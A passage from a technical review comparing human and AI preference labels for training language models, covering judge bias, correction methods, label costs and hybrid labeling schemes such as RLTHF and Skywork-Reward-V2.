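All these students learned by imitation, but an AI labeler only chooses between answers. To match AI feedback more closely, the researchers first fine-tuned Mistral on human-written examples. They then sampled two answers to each prompt, had GPT-4o and Gemini label the pairs, and trained a separate policy on each set of labels with DPO. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for SFT on the models' answers. If the two policies are equally good, a score of 5.2% means each judge gives the policy trained on its labels about 52.6% of the wins.

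A bias of 2.6 points would not explain the large gains over SFT in most AI-feedback studies, but it matters when results are nearly tied. It is larger than the 1.8-point gap that Xu and colleagues found between human and GPT-4o labels on dialogue, although their judge came from a different company than their labeler. The estimate is uncertain because it comes from one pair of models, the score was 7.7% on Arena-Hard but 2.7% on AlpacaEval, and the researchers give no confidence intervals.

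The contrast between 5.2% and 23.6% weakens the argument that a shared evaluator favored AI feedback in Sharma and colleagues' study. In the comparison where GPT-3.5 wrote the example answers, the AI-feedback policy learned from GPT-4 only through its labels, while the SFT policy imitated GPT-4's answers, and GPT-4 then judged both. If imitating a model's answers passes on more of its preferences than training on its labels does, the shared evaluator may have helped the SFT policy more. The comparison in which GPT-4 was both teacher and critic has less of this problem, because both policies learned from GPT-4's answers. An unrelated judge could have settled this by comparing the same policies.

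### What reduced the bias

Li, Sun and colleagues also tested ways of correcting a biased judge, this time against human judgments. They collected pairs in which one answer came from a model they count as GPT-4's student, such as Vicuna or Alpaca, and measured how often the judge wrongly picked the student's answer and how often it wrongly rejected it. The error bias is the first rate minus the second. If GPT-4 picks the student's answer on 30% of the pairs where people preferred the other one, and rejects it on 12% of the pairs where people preferred it, the error bias is 18 points.

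| Method | Error bias |
|---|---|
| No correction | 17.8 |
| Changed prompt | 18.3 |
| Written reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrased answers | 18.7 |
| Automatic calibration | 20.7 |
| Contextual calibration | 7.3 |

Only contextual calibration made a large difference. It uses a separate set of examples to estimate the bias and then adjusts the judge's scores. Paraphrasing did not help, although rewriting answers had lowered the leakage score in the earlier test. The two tests used different models and measures, so developers should not assume that rewriting answers makes a judge fair.

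### When people and AI models judge the same policies

AI judges can reproduce human rankings closely when the systems being compared differ a lot. Li, Sun and colleagues report a correlation of 0.967 between Arena-Hard's rankings and those from human votes on difficult prompts at LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. AlpacaFarm's simulated rankings matched human ones about as closely. Guo and colleagues found that people and Gemini Pro both ranked the online DPO policy well ahead of the policies trained by RLHF and RLAIF.

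A judge can rank a dozen models almost perfectly and still put the wrong one of two close competitors first, so a high correlation across many systems is weak evidence about two policies that differ only in their labels. AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a GPT-4 model as the judge, placed three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 positions higher than human voters at LMArena did, and placed the judge itself one position higher. These shifts are small and involve only four models, but a shift of one position can reverse the order of two neighbors.

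The direct check in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* is closer to the question here. The table sets the four annotators' verdicts beside those of the AI judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, which compared answers to 500 prompts for each row. It omits ties:

| Policy trained on the probe's labels | Compared with | AI judge: wins, losses | People: wins, losses | Smallest human sample that fits |
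|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, DPO | Original labels | 24.0%, 67.0% | 21.7%, 60.9% | 23 |
| Gemma 3 4B, DPO | Random labels | 36.0%, 32.8% | 42.0%, 28.0% | 50 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, DPO | Original labels | 33.6%, 60.6% | 20.9%, 65.1% | 43 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, DPO | Random labels | 39.2%, 32.6% | 28.1%, 28.1% | 32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, IPO | Original labels | 34.4%, 44.8% | 76.2%, 19.0% | 21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, IPO | Random labels | 28.2%, 53.8% | 52.6%, 26.3% | 19 |

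People and the AI judge favored the same policy in only three of the six results, although the paper claims they agreed on all six. People were evenly split on a fourth, and in the two IPO results they favored the opposite policy from the judge. If ties are counted in the probe's favor, as they are in the main results table, people and the judge agree on one of the IPO results but still disagree on the other.

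People made only about 250 comparisons, possibly as few per result as the last column shows, so some of the disagreement could be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the conflict over IPO and the original labels. If people judged 21 pairs, they preferred the probe-label policy 16 to 4, while the AI judge preferred the original-label policy 224 to 172. A preference shared by the labeler and the judge is an unlikely cause, because the probe read Llama's activations and the judge was a Qwen model, so a judge can disagree with people even when it is unrelated to the labeler.

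### What a sound evaluation needs

The final raters should be people who don't know which policy wrote each answer and did not label the training pairs. Otherwise, as in AlpacaFarm, the test may favor the policy trained on the raters' own labels. Raters should also judge whether each answer is correct or satisfactory, since they can prefer an answer that is less so.

Any AI evaluator, including one that helps choose which version of a policy people will see, should be unrelated to the labeler. Models from different companies may still be related, because one may have been trained on the other's output and developers rarely disclose their training data. Using two judges from different model families is a partial check. Neither judge's result is reliable if the two pick different winners, and they may share a bias even when they agree.

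Length needs control as well, preferably during training and not only by a later correction.

The evaluation also needs enough comparisons to detect the difference that matters, roughly 2,400 for a margin of error of ±2 points. An AI judge can supply that many cheaply, but if it favors one policy by 2.6 points, a larger sample only shrinks the margin of error around a result that is still biased by 2.6 points.

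Researchers could have people rate some of the same pairs and subtract the average difference between the AI and human verdicts. If the two disagree on a share $\nu$ of pairs, and AI verdicts are plentiful, the margin of error after this correction is about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\nu}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs that people rate. For two closely matched policies, human ratings alone give the same formula with 0.25 in place of $\nu$. At 10% disagreement, people would need to rate only about 960 pairs for a margin of ±2 points. Above 25%, this simple correction needs more human ratings than an evaluation without the AI judge. Open-ended conversation may well be above that limit, since Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers disagreed with each other on about 37% of pairs.

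## Mixing human and AI labels under a fixed budget

A developer with a fixed budget can have people label some pairs and a model label the rest. This worked well for Xu and colleagues, who had people label the pairs where the AI labels looked wrong. Google's researchers, however, gained nothing by adding AI labels to a full set of human ones. To compare such mixtures fairly, a developer needs to know what each kind of label costs.

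### What a label costs

Lee and colleagues built their 2023 estimate from public price lists. For an AI label, they counted a prompt of 830 tokens and 61 tokens of written reasoning, then doubled the total because the labeler sees each pair in both orders. GPT-4 cost $0.03 per 1,000 tokens read and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens written, so a label cost, in dollars,

$$2\left(830\times\frac{0.03}{1000}+61\times\frac{0.06}{1000}\right)\approx 0.057$$

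which they rounded to $0.06. For a human label, they used the rates of Google Cloud's annotation service, $90 to $129 per 1,000 units of 50 words, or about $0.11 per unit. A post and its two summaries averaged 304 words, which comes to $0.67.

The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators, the higher pay of experts and the cost of setting up AI labeling, which could be considerable. Google's team tested its prompts on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs. New human labels for those pairs would cost $2,000 to $2,700 at $0.67 each, compared with about $5,300 for AI labels on all 92,000 summary pairs. The estimate also uses GPT-4's prices, although the labeler in the experiment was PaLM 2 Large.

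AI labels have since become much cheaper. Yeh and Li's 2025 figure for GPT-4o works out to less than half a cent per pair if the labeler sees each pair in both orders. *Skywork-Reward-V2* puts a human-annotated pair at $0.10 to $0.70, so a human label costs roughly 20 to 160 times as much. This ratio is only a rough guide because the texts and tasks differ, and some of the Skywork researchers labeled pairs without pay. An AI labeler that reasons at length before answering would also cost more than GPT-4o did.

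### Equal numbers and equal spending

The main Google experiment gave both policies the same number of labels. At the 2023 prices, 92,000 human labels for summaries would cost about $62,000, while the same number of AI labels would cost $5,300. A comparison with $5,300 spent on each would therefore use 92,000 AI labels and only 7,900 human labels.

When equal numbers of AI and human labels train equally good policies, AI labels have an advantage at equal spending only if the additional labels the money buys improve the policy. They may not improve it much. By the earlier estimate, the labels from the smallest PaLM 2 model carried about as much information as 19,000 labels from the largest. The smallest model's labels still trained a summarization policy nearly as good as the one trained on the largest model's labels. Lee and colleagues did not test a policy trained on 7,900 human labels.

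Systematic errors also limit what a larger number of AI labels can achieve. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the longer of two answers. People do so 60% of the time, but the AI labeler does so 65% of the time. With a budget $B$, the expected squared errors of the two estimates are about

$$E_{\text{AI}} = b^2 + \frac{v\,c_{\text{AI}}}{B}, \qquad E_{\text{human}} = \frac{v\,c_{\text{human}}}{B}$$

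where $b$ is the AI labeler's systematic error (0.05), $v$ is the random variation of a single label (about 0.24) and $c$ is the cost of a label. The two errors are equal at

$$B^* = \frac{v\,(c_{\text{human}}-c_{\text{AI}})}{b^2}$$

which is about $59 at Google's prices. Below that, the AI labels give the better estimate because there are so many of them. Above it, the human labels do, because buying more AI labels does not reduce $b$. A reward model has to learn many such tendencies at once, so its break-even budget would be much larger.

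Making AI labels free would raise the break-even budget only from $59 to $64, but halving the labeler's systematic error would quadruple it. A developer who already has plenty of AI labels may therefore gain more by paying to find and correct errors in them than by buying more.

In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) study the related problem of how to split a fixed budget between correct labels and people's preferences over AI outputs. Their method learns which data to buy, and they prove that its estimates are as precise as possible when the dataset is large. The proof does not cover the quality of trained policies.

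### Adding AI labels to a full human set

Lee and colleagues tried combining the two kinds of label on summaries. They trained one reward model on the human labels together with labels from PaLM 2 Large, and compared the resulting policy with one trained on human labels alone. People judged the summaries:

| Comparison | Win rate | Length-corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of label against SFT | 71% | 61% |
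| Human labels alone against SFT | 74% | 67% |
| Both kinds against human labels alone | 48% | 46% |

The two policies did not differ significantly, so the result does not show that the AI labels did harm, but it gives a developer who already has 92,000 human labels little reason to add AI ones. Human and AI labels had each trained about equally good policies on this task, so either set may already have contained most of what the small reward model could learn.

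The mixture in the experiment contained all the human labels and cost more than they did alone, so the experiment did not test a fixed budget. It also did not direct people to the pairs where their judgment would help most. Lee and colleagues suggest two other designs, but tested neither. A developer could first train a policy on AI labels and then collect human labels on that policy's answers, or could use far more AI labels than human ones.

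### Choosing which pairs people label

Miranda and colleagues' hybrid preference routing (HyPER) is a method for deciding which pairs people should label and which a model should label. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes HyPER as predicting how well a reward model would perform after training on each of several candidate mixtures, then using those predictions to assign the pairs. Judging whole mixtures makes sense because the value of a human label depends on the other human labels, and a tenth label on nearly identical questions probably adds less than the first.

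Miranda and colleagues tested reward models and best-of-N selection, in which a reward model picks the best of several answers from a policy that receives no further training. They left open whether the benefit carries over to policies trained with DPO or reinforcement learning. *Who Should We Listen to More?* trains a policy with DPO, using a limited budget for human labels on selected pairs and the AI labeler's probabilities for the rest. It tests whether the policy better predicts the preferences of different personas, which doesn't establish whether people prefer the answers it writes.

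Xu and colleagues provide the most direct test on trained policies. Their method, RLTHF, identifies AI labels that do not fit the pattern of the others. GPT-4o labels every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels. For each pair, they subtract the reward model's score for the rejected answer from its score for the preferred one. A large positive gap means the label fits what the reward model learned from the rest of the data. Suppose GPT-4o usually prefers summaries that include the key facts but on one pair chooses a summary that omits them. The reward model might score that summary 0.6 and the other 1.4, which gives a gap of −0.8 and marks the label as suspect.

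The researchers sort the pairs by this gap. They automatically reverse the labels with the most negative gaps and send the next most doubtful pairs to people. They then train a new reward model on the human labels and the AI labels with large positive gaps, repeating the human labels several times to give them more weight. They leave out many of the doubtful AI labels in between. After several rounds on a quarter of the dataset, they use the final reward model to relabel all the pairs for DPO.

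People labeled 6% of the full dataset for dialogue and 7% for summaries. For comparison, Xu and colleagues spent the same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the trained policies against the SFT model, with these win rates:

| Labels used for DPO | Dialogue, GPT-4o as labeler | Summaries, GPT-4o as labeler | Summaries, GPT-4o mini as labeler |
|---|---|---|---|
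| AI labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% | 56.4% |
| AI labels and random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% | 57.5% |
| AI labels and targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% | 62.4% |
| Corrected human labels for all pairs | 55.7% | 60.2% | 60.2% |

The targeted mixture beat the random one by 2.5 to 5.6 points at the same labeling cost, which is the closest any of these studies comes to a fixed-budget comparison of policies. The targeted mixture's lead of about two points over the full set of corrected human labels is close to the margin of error. The weaker labeler, GPT-4o mini, did as well as GPT-4o once people had corrected its labels, which suggests that a developer could save money on the AI labeler too.

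At Google's 2023 prices, labeling 92,000 pairs this way would cost about $9,600, less than a sixth of what it would cost to have humans label every pair. This estimate excludes the cost of the computation for training several reward models.

The share of human labels needed in practice may be higher than 6–7%, because the targeted labels probably came from the human set that a reward model had corrected. The test labels were probably corrected as well, since reward models trained on RLTHF's relabeled data reached 91.8% accuracy on dialogue, while Google's reached only 72–76% on the crowdworkers' original choices. Labels that a reward model has made consistent are easier for another reward model to learn. Real annotators would disagree more, so a few thousand of their labels might not be enough.

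### Why selection was not enough

Xu and colleagues also removed parts of their method to see which ones mattered. These are the reward models' accuracies after five rounds, by which point people had labeled about 5% of the full dataset in the versions that used them:

| Version | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, AI labels only | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
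| Targeted human labels, without extra weight or removal of doubtful AI labels | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Targeted human labels alone hardly helped, and neither did removing doubtful AI labels without using any human ones. Combining the two and giving the human labels extra weight raised accuracy by 12.7 points on dialogue and 9.0 on summaries. A few human corrections can make little difference if many uncorrected AI labels of the same kind remain in the training data.

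This result makes the comparison with random human labels harder to interpret. If the random mixture lacked the extra weighting and the removal of doubtful labels, as its description suggests, the gap between the two policies reflects those steps as well as the choice of pairs. Testing randomly chosen human labels with all the other steps in place would show what selection adds.

RLTHF can also miss the errors that matter most. If GPT-4o consistently labels longer answers as better, the reward model learns that bias and the affected labels get large positive gaps, so the method treats them as reliable and does not send them to people. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the most confident labels, but it covers less than 0.1% of the data and is meant to catch a major misunderstanding of the task. A developer worried about systematic bias would also need to send people some random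 pairs, even though most of those labels would be correct.

### Human labels as examples for an AI labeler

*Skywork-Reward-V2* uses human labels to guide AI labeling on a much larger scale. The Chinese company Skywork AI gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million after checking them. Fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human verification.

The first stage covers up to a million pairs in eight rounds. In each round, the researchers test the current reward model on human-verified pairs and look for unverified pairs that resemble its mistakes. If the model gives probability $p$ to the human choice, the number of similar pairs they retrieve is

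$$k=\begin{cases}8 & \text{if } p\le 0.5\\ \lceil 8(1-p)\rceil & \text{if } p>0.5\end{cases}$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A pair that the model gets wrong brings in eight similar ones, a narrow success at $p=0.6$ brings in four, and a confident one at $p=0.9$ brings in one. Several language models then label the new pairs, with similar human-labeled pairs in their prompts as examples. The human labels thus serve twice, first to find the reward model's weak spots and then to show the AI labelers how people judged similar cases.

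The second stage needs no new human labels. It checks the remaining data with two reward models, the best one from the first stage and a "gold" one trained only on human-verified pairs. When the first-stage model's prediction differs from a pair's existing label, language models judge the pair again using human-labeled examples. People who reviewed a sample agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models kept and 92% of those they reversed.

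To separate human guidance from AI curation, the researchers repeated the first stage with only language models and a reward model as the filter. The scores are reward-model averages on a set of benchmarks, from an earlier version of the dataset:

| Treatment of the data | Start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| AI filtering without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
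| The same, with rejected pairs reversed and kept | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| Filtering with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, with rejected pairs reversed and kept | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Human guidance makes a difference of 4.8 points when rejected pairs are dropped and 8.5 points when they are reversed. The guided data contain both the human labels and the AI labels they improved, so these figures combine the effect of including human labels with the effect of improving the AI labels.

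A smaller experiment on the first round better separates the human and AI contributions. Filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Adding similar human-labeled examples to the prompts raised it another 0.9 points. Filtering by people gave the largest gain, 2.3 points over the starting model. AI filtering may have added little because language models had already labeled much of the public data, so the weak result does not show that AI labels are useless in general.

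The value of the human labels depended heavily on the information and tools annotators had. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had a description of the task and criteria for each pair, and 3.2 points when they could use search engines and language models as well. The researchers count all three setups as human annotation because a person makes the final decision. A developer who buys more human labels but saves on instructions and tools could therefore get much less from the same budget.

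### Selection, quantity and trained policies

In the Skywork experiments, adding more preference pairs helped only when the pairs had been checked. After the first stage, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the initial reward model. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 290,000 checked pairs, or 1.8% of an earlier 16-million-pair collection, outscored the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Performance kept rising as the researchers added more checked pairs.

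All these ablations measure reward models, and Malik and colleagues found that reward models with quite different benchmark scores can train similarly good policies. The Skywork researchers did use their finished reward models to train policies, starting from an SFT version of Llama 3.1 8B that averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks. Reinforcement learning with the new 8-billion-parameter reward model raised that average to 40.9, while an earlier Skywork reward model of the same size lowered it to 31.6. The new data therefore seem to have improved the policy as well as the reward model. But the two reward models differ in the amount of data as well as its curation, and the researchers didn't train a policy on the version without human guidance, so the effect of human guidance on a policy remains unmeasured.

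The evidence from trained policies favors choosing carefully which pairs humans label over simply collecting more human labels. Google's mixture contained the most human labels but did no better than human labels alone, while RLTHF improved on AI labels with a small share of human ones. The two studies differ in their models, training algorithms and judges, and only Google's used human raters. RLTHF's gain also depends on discarding doubtful AI labels, so a developer who copies only its method of choosing pairs for humans to label should expect a much smaller gain.

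For planning a budget, *Skywork-Reward-V2* adds up the cost of each kind of label:

$$B \approx c_H n_H + c_G n_G + c_F n_F$$

Here $n_H$ is the number of human-verified pairs, $n_G$ the number that AI labelers judge with human examples, and $n_F$ the number that go through automatic filtering. The researchers assume prices of $0.50, $0.05 and $0.01 per pair. In their example with a $50,000 budget, they spend half on 50,000 human labels and the rest on 500,000 guided AI labels plus several million filtered pairs. The guided labels alone would cost the remaining $25,000, so the example exceeds its budget. A split that fits is $25,000 for 50,000 human labels, $15,000 for 300,000 guided AI labels and $10,000 for a million filtered pairs. People would then label under 4% of the pairs, and their labels would account for half the cost.
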